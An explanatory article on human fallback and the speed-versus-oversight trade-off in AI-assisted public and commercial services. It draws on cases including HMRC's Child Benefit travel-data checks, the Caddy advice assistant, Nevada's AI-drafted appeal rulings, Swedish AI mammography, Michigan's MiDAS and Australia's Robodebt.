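# Human fallback in AI-assisted services and its cost in speed

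## What is a human fallback?

A human fallback is a person, reachable from an automated process, who can take over a case and change its outcome. The idea applies to any service that deals with the public through software, such as a benefits office that compares databases to find ineligible claims, a bank with a chatbot, or a clinic that books patients through a phone menu. Many of these services now use artificial intelligence (AI). Some give it to staff, who still do part of the work but get more done or do it better. This is known as amplification or augmentation. Others let AI deal with the public directly. One proposal would require both kinds of service, whatever else they automate, to let people leave the automated process and reach a human who can act. Supporters see this as basic protection against errors that testing missed. Critics answer that human staff are slow, expensive and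 often make mistakes too.

### Before, during and after

Suppose a self-employed mother in Belfast calls to ask why her Child Benefit has stopped. She flew abroad for a holiday, landed in Dublin on the way home and drove north across the land border, so no airline has a record of her return to the UK. A computer match between benefit records and travel data therefore shows her leaving the country and never coming back. She is fictional, but the matching and this gap in it are real. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes both. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, opened 23,794 enquiries based on such matches between August and October 2025. It suspended each payment as soon as it opened the enquiry, and only then wrote to ask for proof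 of residence. The matching was ordinary data comparison, far simpler than a modern AI system, but the caller's problem is the same either way.

A human could enter her case at three points. Before the match, she could opt out. An opt-out is a choice, which only the affected person can make, to be served by a human instead of the automated process. For her, it would have meant asking an official to check her residence some other way. Opt-outs are awkward in fraud control because the people with the most to hide would be the first to use them. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the US Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies to offer an opt-out but exempted AI used only to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

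An escalation is the transfer of a case from the machine to a human while the case is still in progress. The caller may ask for a person, a member of staff may spot something odd and pull the case out of the automated process, or the machine may hand it over. In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft advises developers to find the level of uncertainty beyond which failure becomes more likely or more damaging, and to have the system fall back at that point to a simpler automated method or to a human. The guidance also lists ways this can go wrong, including hand-offs that come too late and users who cannot tell what to do next.

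HMRC tried escalation twice. According to the National Audit Office, it invited claimants to telephone interviews in its 2024 pilot, but few attended and it dropped the step. In autumn 2025, as complaints mounted, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. HMRC thinks this explains why it confirmed only 38% of the cases in that rollout as ineligible, against 54% in the pilot. The lower rate could mean that honest claimants were finally able to reach someone, or that some dishonest ones found it easier to pass the check. The percentages don't show which, and HMRC also changed other parts of the process between the pilot and the rollout.

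After the decision, the claimant or someone acting for her could appeal, which means asking a human to reconsider an automated outcome. HMRC's claimants could request a Mandatory Reconsideration, a formal review by the department, or go on to an appeal. By then, the claimant had been without her money since the enquiry opened.

A route to a person is a human fallback only if that person can change the result. A call-centre worker who can only read a decision letter back to the caller is not a fallback.

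### In the loop, on the loop

A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the machine and can intervene but need not act on each case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the difference as causal, with the person in the loop acting as a gate that every decision must pass through and the person on the loop as a switch that can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. An official is a gate if software executes a suggestion only after the official approves it, and a switch if the software executes it unless the official vetoes it within a minute.

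Researchers define "in the loop" differently. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort arrangements by how much the human can contribute. In their example, a driver using a route planner may accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or work out the journey with the machine. They call the accept-or-reject case "trivial monitoring" and classify it as human on the loop, whereas Baum and Laux count any compulsory sign-off as in the loop, however routine.

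Under either scheme, the terms describe where a member of staff stands in relation to the machine, not whether the public can reach that person. A service can therefore have a person approve every case and still offer no fallback. During the pilot, experienced HMRC officials searched payroll tax records for signs of a UK job before the department opened an enquiry, which removed 12% of the matches. This human-in-the-loop check was useful, but payroll records do not cover the self-employed, as HMRC knew. An official checking the Belfast caller's case would have found no wages and let the suspension go ahead. Her drive from Dublin would have saved her, but it was not in any file the official could open, so she needed to be able to tell someone about it.

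In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises Dutch municipal caseworkers, who make the final decision on each applicant. Eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices mapped the system and looked for ways it could do harm. The hazards they foresaw included denial of benefits and people's inability to contest wrongful decisions, even though a caseworker makes every decision. Nobody counted actual cases. The city's public register describes a complaints procedure, so the worry is presumably about whether people can use it.

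A reviewer can also be present and contribute nothing. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, has not become an overseer. Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient power and insufficient reaction time among the ways such arrangements fail. Conversely, a service can have a good fallback with no human in the loop. For example, a library could renew loans and issue fines automatically, and still have a librarian at the desk who can cancel a fine on the spot.

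### The Blueprint principle

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes in detail what a fallback should offer. "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback" is the last of its five principles for protecting the American public from harm by automated systems. The paper covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, even one as simple as a database match.

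Under the principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". What is appropriate depends on reasonable expectations in the context, with a focus on broad accessibility and on preventing especially harmful effects. No regulator enforces the paper, so the organisation running the system decides whether its own customers' expectations are reasonable. People should also have timely human consideration and remedy when the system fails, makes an error, or produces a result they want to contest, and this part of the principle is not limited to "where appropriate".

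The White House companion text lists seven qualities for that second half. A *proportionate* fallback has more staff and closer oversight when the system has more power over people's lives. An *accessible* one is easy to find and use, and the service has tested it on people who had trouble with the automated version, since they are the most likely to need it. A *convenient* one is not unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated route. An *equitable* one produces outcomes comparable to those of the automated system and is accessible to underserved communities. What counts as *timely* varies, but for time-critical systems, including any that can withhold wages or cause immediate financial penalties, help should be available immediately, or before the harm occurs where possible. *Effective* is the most demanding quality, because when a human overrules the machine, the organisation has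 to apply the new decision throughout the system, reverse the consequences of the old one and guard against a repeat of the error. The fallback must also be *maintained* for as long as the automated system is in use.

The drafters also wanted regular public reports on the number and type of requests for a human, the number of people who had to ask again, the mean wait for each type of request, and the maximum wait. In sensitive domains such as health and criminal justice, they wanted a human to consider any high-risk decision before it was made, in addition to the fallback.

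The Blueprint itself was never binding. Its opening disclaimer states that it is not US government policy and creates no legal right. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how the 2024 memorandum gave parts of it force over federal agencies (Friedler helped write the Blueprint). The memorandum's replacement, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has no general opt-out but keeps human review and appeal, now qualified by "when appropriate".

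### A minimum that someone can measure

Adjectives such as "convenient" and "equitable" are hard to audit. Cut down to what an outsider could check, the principle comes to something like this:

1. People can find the route. Testers, including disabled people and people who have already failed with the automated system, try to reach a human unaided. The measure is how many succeed and how long they take.
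2. The wait has a limit. The service publishes a maximum, and reports the longest actual wait beside the mean, because a respectable mean can hide a few people who waited for months. The clock should run until the correction takes effect and not merely until someone picks up the phone. HMRC could not give the auditors an average time for reinstating payments.
3. The person who answers has the file and the power to change the result. Two figures capture most of this: the share of cases that the first human settles without another transfer, and the share of people who come back with the same problem.
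4. Choosing a human carries no penalty. The service compares time, paperwork, cost and success rates for similar cases on both routes. "Similar" matters here, since people who ask for a human may well have harder cases, and a raw comparison would then make the human route look worse than it is.
5. The route works when the machine is down. The service switches the automated system off in a drill and counts the share of ordinary cases that staff can still finish. A helpline whose staff depend on the same system as the chatbot will go down with it.

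The list has no thresholds, and a single set would make little sense because some problems are more urgent than others. Someone locked out of a building by a faulty card reader needs a human within minutes, while a person with a query about a pension forecast can wait a few days. Passing all five also doesn't guarantee that the human gets the answer right. The Blueprint acknowledges that a fallback won't always do so, and one reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

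### Speed versus oversight

Every item on the list takes staff time, so more human checking makes a service slower or more expensive. This is the speed-versus-oversight trade-off. In a few settings any delay is unacceptable. The Office of Management and Budget gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm, where waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose. Usually some delay is acceptable, and HMRC has tried both less checking and more. Staffing was a key reason it dropped the payroll check from the start of the process in 2025. It could not get the experienced officials it had planned on, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead. When it resumed enquiries in March 2026, it restored the check, made follow-up calls to claimants and capped new cases at 50 a week. At that pace, the 23,794 enquiries of the first rollout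 would have taken about nine years. The cap was a precaution that HMRC doubled within weeks, so the payroll check alone does not account for that figure. The faster process also took more staff time than it first appeared to. By February 2026, HMRC staff had handled more than 22,500 calls from the people caught up in it.

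## How do AI systems amplify the work of service staff?

HMRC's travel-data match created work for its staff as well as saving some. Services that buy AI usually hope it will save work without creating more, whether it supports their staff or deals directly with the public.

Suppose a customer calls a water company about a bill that looks too high. If the company uses AI to assist its staff, an adviser answers the phone while software follows the conversation, searches the company's guidance and suggests replies on the adviser's screen. The adviser can use, change or ignore each suggestion. Afterwards the software may write up the call, or sort the next morning's letters by urgency. The adviser may still lack the power to correct the bill, but the company doesn't need to build a separate route to a human because the customer has been talking to one from the start.

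When AI deals with customers directly, a chatbot or automated voice works out what the customer wants, looks up the account, and either answers the question or makes the change. If it can't finish, or the customer asks for a person, it passes the case to staff, ideally with a record of the conversation so that nobody has to start again. Staff see only these cases and the kinds of problem the company never gave to the AI. The company has to arrange for this human help by letting customers ask for it, putting the option where they will find it, paying people to take the calls, and giving them the power to correct bills. The chatbot will run just as well if the company leaves out any of these steps.

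### Suggestions for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant.

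The gain varied widely around this average. In their 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 34% gain for novices and low-skilled workers, and almost none for the most experienced. The published version adds that weaker agents became both faster and better, while the strongest became slightly faster and slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the assistant passes on the habits of good agents to newer ones, who then learn the job sooner. This is good for most callers but less so for human fallback, because a company would presumably want its best agents to take the cases that software can't handle, and the suggestions helped those agents least.

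The study's first draft dates from April 2023, so its assistant was far weaker than anything a company would buy today, and the 15% figure is a poor guide to the gain from a current one. Later work gives more reason to expect the gain to vary with the task. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Narayandas (2026) in which AI assistance made some online chats faster and their customers happier, but did poorly when the agent had to make up for an earlier failure by the service. People who ask for a human have often already experienced such a failure.

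The gains seem smaller in office work. DWP, the UK's benefits department, ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. In January 2026 it estimated that the tool saved staff 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of a working day. The two figures come from different tools and tasks, so they don't show whether AI assistance is getting better or worse.

### Caddy and its supervisors

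Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales on benefits, debt, housing and similar problems. It is short of experienced supervisors. Trainee advisers used to message a supervisor whenever a case was beyond them, and as demand grew, supervisors fell behind and clients waited longer. The UK government's Incubator for AI, which builds software for public services, worked with Citizens Advice offices around Manchester on an assistant called Caddy that drafts the supervisor's answer.

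Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how the AI assistant Caddy worked in the pilot. Clients never dealt with Caddy themselves. An adviser types in a client's question, and Caddy searches GOV.UK and the Citizens Advice website and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser gets the answer with the supervisor's notes and explains it to the client. After a thumbs down, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the developers' documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

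Six offices tried Caddy, a customer service AI assistant, on more than 1,000 calls and compared the advisers who used it with a control group. Supervisors passed on 80% of its draft answers without changing them. Getting an answer, including the supervisor's check, took about four minutes instead of ten. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* also reports that they were one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. In the government's own summary, *Caddy*, this becomes the stronger claim that they were one and a half times more likely to resolve it. An adviser's belief that a problem is solved is useful evidence, but the number of clients who had to come back would be better.

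Supervisors are there to catch the other 20% of drafts. Some failed because two websites did not cover specialised benefit and debt questions, and others because the adviser asked a vague question. But the check limited the time Caddy could save, since every answer still had to wait for one of the few people qualified to approve it. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. The team began to consider allowing this for experienced advisers, and building a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review and might one day feed a public chatbot.

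Caddy has since spread to more than 40 offices, with over 70 on the waiting list, and the incubator hopes to reach all 250. During the pilot, a supervisor had to review every answer. But by September 2026, the incubator wrote in *Building better frontline services* that Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", without explaining who decides that or how. If supervisors now see fewer drafts, more errors will probably reach advisers, though a client can still argue with the adviser.

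### Nevada's draft rulings

In Nevada, an AI tool drafts rulings on appeals over unemployment benefits. When the pandemic closed the state's hotels and casinos, weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. Applicants the state refused could appeal to a referee, who hears the evidence and writes a ruling, and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000. More than 10,000 were still waiting in the summer of 2024, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The state's employment department (DETR) chose to buy the tool from Google. Its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, later said that hiring would not have solved the problem, because few people know enough law to hear these cases.

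The referee still holds the hearing, by video. Software transcribes it, and the AI goes through the transcript and the documents, looks up the relevant law and drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee checks the draft and signs it, or rewrites it if they disagree. Under the original plan, described in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the department then looks into why the two versions differed. Officials expected the system to cut the time to produce a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

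Accounts of what happened next conflict. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Stanfield described the tool as already in use. He said that the AI took two minutes, the referee took another three to five, and the backlog was "pretty much caught up". In its award entry for the project, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR claimed that the tool cut turnaround by up to 75% and that the department consistently beat federal timeliness standards.

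Yet in March 2026 the department was planning to start using the tool "in the coming weeks", according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, which AP (2026) also carried. Poor accuracy had delayed the launch. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that his staff had fixed both faults, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The contract requires the tool to produce drafts that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten.

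The later account is more credible because it includes the department's own admission of delay, and people writing award entries have little reason to dwell on problems. The 2025 figures may have come from tests, but even if they didn't, they aren't reliable evidence of results in ordinary use.

The five minutes also cover only the draft. The department expects the referee's review to add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from ten minutes to several hours. So a three-hour case would shrink to about half an hour, while a ten-minute case would take longer unless the referee skipped the tool or rushed the review. How much time Nevada saves depends on its mix of simple and difficult appeals.

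For a claimant, the referee is the human fallback, and the tool writes the first draft of the referee's ruling. Stanfield's defence is that referees were at the hearing and know what to look for. This is a real advantage that a reviewer working only from a file doesn't have. Pasquale (2025), a law professor at Cornell, doubts in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that it is enough. He worries that referees will sign whatever sounds plausible to raise their measured output, and argues that the official who decides should personally work through the claimant's arguments. Both can be right. A referee who remembers the hearing will notice a wrong date or an invented witness. But people often discover that their reasoning doesn't hold only when they try to write it down, and the tool takes over that writing.

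Mistakes at this stage may also be hard to undo. Pasquale repeats legal experts' warning that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its judgement for the referee's, so a bad draft that a referee has signed could survive a further appeal. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll treats the tool as now live and complains that claimants cannot opt out.

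### Sorting mammograms

The strongest evidence for AI that assists staff comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which takes a great deal of specialist time even though most results are normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas.

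Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include tumours that the screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93. That 12% difference is too small to rule out chance, but the trial did show what it set out to show, that the AI method was not meaningfully worse on this measure.

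ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 44% cut in the number of readings, a figure from the trial's interim results, published in 2023. Sending every scan to one radiologist instead of two would have halved the readings, so a 44% cut means that roughly nine scans in ten had a single human reader. Every woman still had at least one. Caddy's pilot gave each draft the same check, whereas the Swedish method used the second radiologist's time for the scans most likely to show cancer.

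This worked partly because the task is narrow and the trial could find out afterwards who had cancer. The Incubator for AI had less success with prescriptions. It hoped to build a tool to help pharmacists spot dangerous combinations of medicines, but the available health records were not good enough, so it ran a study called Medguard instead. Experts reviewed 277 cases. The AI found every known prescribing problem and raised false alarms for 17% of patients, which might be tolerable in a tool that only flagged cases for a pharmacist. But it both identified all the relevant problems and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. It failed in the rest mostly because it reasoned badly about the individual patient's circumstances. An AI may therefore be good enough to choose which cases a person sees first but far from good enough to advise on them.

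### When the AI answers first

In May 2026, the UK government launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about government services, in its mobile app. In the pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), written by the team that built the chatbot, reports that its accuracy score rose from 76% to 90%, as marked by subject experts and automated tools. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. Some said it had saved them a phone call.

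Much of the chatbot's purpose is to reduce phone calls. DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the launch announcement from the UK's technology department, reports that some government call centres receive around 100,000 calls a day and suggests that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. If half of one such centre's callers used it instead, and it got one answer in ten wrong, about 5,000 people a day would get a wrong answer, and many wouldn't know it. Human advisers also make mistakes, so this may be no worse than the phone line, but people who get bad advice from a chatbot need somewhere to take the problem.

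GOV.UK Chat also draws only on published guidance, so it can explain how Child Benefit works but not why one mother's payment stopped. The caller from Belfast would still have to ring HMRC. The chatbot could help her indirectly by keeping people with simpler questions out of the queue, as long as HMRC kept enough staff to answer.

The US state of Nebraska plans to extend an AI assistant across state government after trying it at its Department of Motor Vehicles. According to StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026), the department's deputy director credits the assistant with more than 3,400 referrals to online services and with helping to cut calls by 20% in some areas. Calls could fall because the assistant solved people's problems or because people gave up, so the state would need to know how many residents finished what they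 came to do.

A company can build human fallback into its AI service. Wang and colleagues describe how Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, assigns a named worker to each chat that the AI handles. The worker can watch the chat and take over, either on their own judgement or when a monitoring algorithm flags trouble. Other firms make customers search for a way to reach a human. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports that Citizens Advice, whose own clients always speak to a human, has called on banks, energy companies and other essential services to guarantee a "right to talk to a human".

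Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known firm to have cut back on human support and then partly reversed the decision. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, doing work it said was equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again for remote jobs with flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person.

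Klarna did not give up on AI, though people often tell the story that way. In November 2025 it estimated that its assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, more than when it started. The company kept the AI as the first point of contact and spent more on the staff who support it. All of these figures are Klarna's own, and the 853 figure estimates how many people it would otherwise need. It does not measure how well the assistant handled difficult cases.

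### Where the saved time goes

An agent who works 15% faster with AI software can help more customers or spend more time with the difficult ones. The company could instead use the same software to do the work of 100 agents with 87 and let the other 13 go.

Public bodies mostly promise better service. The Incubator for AI offers councils a note-taking tool called Minute on the grounds that social workers spend about 80% of their time at computers and only 20% with people. The Ministry of Justice adapted it for probation officers, and early results show it halves the time they spend on notes. The UK's Home Office expects a new AI system that redirects calls made to the police non-emergency line by mistake to save up to £8.5 million a year. In the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, the policing minister says forces can put the money back into fighting crime.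 A later budget could change these plans for the savings.

AI is most likely to amplify staff rather than replace them where staff are already scarce. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the Swedish researchers think their results could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly because health workers are in short supply. A hospital that can't fill its radiology posts has no surplus staff to dismiss, so the hours saved go to other patients. Nevada also had a shortage of referees. A call centre with plenty of applicants and a target for cost per call is under more pressure to use the hours saved to cut staff.

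A company that uses an AI assistant to go from 100 agents to 87 also loses 13 people who could have served as a fallback. If it has judged the cut well, customers will notice no difference on an ordinary day. But when the assistant breaks down, the remaining 87 agents have to handle the same number of callers at the old, slower speed.

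## What happens when people cannot reach a person who can help?

People harmed by an automated decision can be worse off than a customer who waits an hour for one of 87 overstretched agents but does speak to someone. The service may have no human for them to ask, or they may be unable to find one. If they do reach someone, that person may be unable to change the result, or may change it too late to undo the damage. Michigan and Australia each ran a benefits scheme that failed people in all four ways. In both schemes, some of the harm came from the rule the software applied, and a clerk applying the same rule would have caused it too.

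### Nobody to ask

Colorado once required people claiming unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone. According to the White House, no human alternative was readily available, so many people could not get their benefits. It was reasonable to ask for proof of identity, but some claimants needed another way to provide it. An official who could check driving licences at a counter would have solved the problem almost completely.

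In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $52 million computer system. The agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it had overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

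MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the earnings that claimants reported. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes what happened when they did not match. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, it recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant had indicated that any mistake was unintentional. The program had no way to establish intent. The system then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted tax refunds, and after that the agency took part of the person's wages. In one plaintiff's file, cases went from "pending adjudication" to closed within seconds,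 between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and that November the US Department of Labor formally found that the decisions had broken federal rules. Reviewers then re-examined 22,427 of the fraud findings and overturned 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate is the share of these findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims.

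Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) later gave a fuller count, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the computer had opened the case and passed it to an investigator.

The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, although the agency presumably didn't choose at random which cases its investigators saw. But 44% is still terrible. The court's account suggests this was because staff who made fraud decisions used the same rules as the software, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

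CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy advising the agency, had proposed a process closer to a human in the loop, in which the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation, so accepting it would still have been easier. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed too punitive, though that reluctance may have been the agency's best safeguard.

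In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. A person who could ask about intent, and had the authority to accept the answer, would have spared them the accusation and the penalty, though they would still have had to repay the money.

### A route people cannot find

Anyone Michigan accused of fraud could appeal to an administrative law judge within 30 days, but many people never knew they had something to appeal. The agency posted notices to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check, or mailed them to old addresses. It sent two different notices with the same title and form number, and did not mention in either that it could accept a late appeal if there was a good reason for the delay.

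One of the plaintiffs spoke to the agency while her case was open. In October 2014 it had mailed a fraud questionnaire, and then a notice, to an address in Flint that she believes she had already left. The notice came back undelivered. That December she phoned to unlock her online account and gave her new address, but the agency did not send the questionnaire again. Two weeks later it issued a finding of fraud. She says this never reached her either, and that she found out when the state intercepted her federal tax refund. She appealed late and won in May 2017. Agency employees, not the software, had taken nearly every step in her file, and one question during the December call might have settled the matter.

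The district court held that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for two agency supervisors against the four residents still suing. By then the case covered only people whom the state had offered several protections before cutting off any benefits, and the court found that these procedures did not violate clearly established law.

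In much of the US, election officials contact voters who need help instead of waiting for them to ask. Many states use software to compare the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file, but it works less well for some voters, including people with disabilities and people who have changed their names. The White House reports that at least 24 states require officials to let voters correct a ballot that has wrongly failed this check. Depending on the state, an official phones, emails or writes to the voter. The White House is also satisfied with airport identity checks, because staff supervise the machines and can help passengers the machines misidentify, though passengers need to know that they can ask.

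Chatbots can fail in a more irritating way, by offering a human and then not providing one. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes a PayPal customer whose account hackers had emptied. PayPal's automated assistant told her that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it made the same offer again. This happened four times. She also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no reply. After two weeks Elliott, who runs a consumer advocacy organisation, contacted the company on her behalf. Someone from PayPal then phoned her, apologised and returned her $125.

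This is a very clear case for a human fallback. PayPal employed people who could fix the problem, and they fixed it once they knew about it, though they could not have prevented the theft. Staff who restore accounts quickly can also help thieves posing as the owner, which is one reason not to rush them.

How often this happens is much less clear, since people write to a consumer advocate when things have gone wrong. *AB 1609* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the problem "chatbot purgatory". It cites an Ipsos survey in which 85% of respondents said they usually needed a human to solve their problem, and only 35% said that chatbots solved problems effectively. But the survey measures opinions of chatbots, and people remember a bad experience more easily than a password reset that worked. The share of requests for a human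 that succeed would be a more useful figure. Respondents were also judging weaker chatbots than today's. Better chatbots will misunderstand fewer requests, but customers still won't reach a person if the company hasn't hired agents to help them.

### Staff who cannot change the outcome

The White House also describes a hospital that denied a patient pain medication because its software had confused her medication history with her dog's. The case comes from a 2021 *Wired* article by Maia Szalavitz. Even after the patient tracked down the explanation herself, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

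The patient had already reached qualified people and could explain the problem in one sentence. A second doctor in the same hospital would probably have been just as afraid, presumably of being blamed if something went wrong after they ignored the software. The patient needed someone who could correct the record, so that the next doctor wouldn't see the same error, and a hospital that would support a doctor for overriding a result they knew to be wrong. The rule to check a patient's medication history before prescribing was reasonable, but the data were wrong. A person with the right authority can fix this sort of mistake in minutes.

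In Michigan, policy denied staff the power to help. After MiDAS made a fraud finding final, many claimants first heard from the department that collected the debts, and some called it. According to a later ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, when callers asked about the finding or how to appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The head of the department, who had run it since 1999, had no power to stop collection.

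### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It was meant to recover overpaid benefits, but its calculation was wrong for anyone whose income went up and down. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) explains that the benefits department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

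Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation spreads the earnings over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so it shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of the claim and a corresponding debt. Social security law required the department to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight. Michigan had a similar practice, called "income spreading". One plaintiff's file there showed her earning exactly $733.45 a week for nearly three months.

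The department then told the person to explain the difference. If they didn't, they owed the money. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, describes what happened to those who tried. For some periods the letters had no phone number, and they did not explain how the debt had arisen. The department directed people to a website to upload payslips and bank statements, sometimes several years old, although it had the legal power to demand these documents from employers and banks itself. People who went to an office of Centrelink, the benefits service, or got through by phone often couldn't resolve the problem. The department had hired short-term staff to handle the enquiries, and they did not know enough to do so.

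One recipient who had argued with staff by phone told a Senate committee, "my circumstances haven't changed. How do you fight that?" *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022) reproduces the committee's report.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, delivered its final report in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission also said that automation's removal of "the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

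In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a Centrelink officer told to average the tax records would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly. One version of the programme was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the department automated the process to raise as many debts in a week as it usually raised in a year. At the old pace, far fewer people would have received a false debt before someone stopped the scheme.

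A human fallback with real power would have helped the people who reached it. An officer could have worked out someone's fortnightly income from their payslips and cancelled the debt. But averaging let the department skip this work, and doing it for everyone who asked would have used up much of the money the scheme was meant to save.

Some people did get a proper human decision, but that didn't stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. The government continued even though it also had legal advice that the method was unlawful. Each successful appeal could help only the person who had brought it, because the department didn't apply the tribunal's reasoning to other cases. The White House's principle that an organisation should guard against repeating an error it has corrected would have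 covered this if the department had followed something similar. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people.

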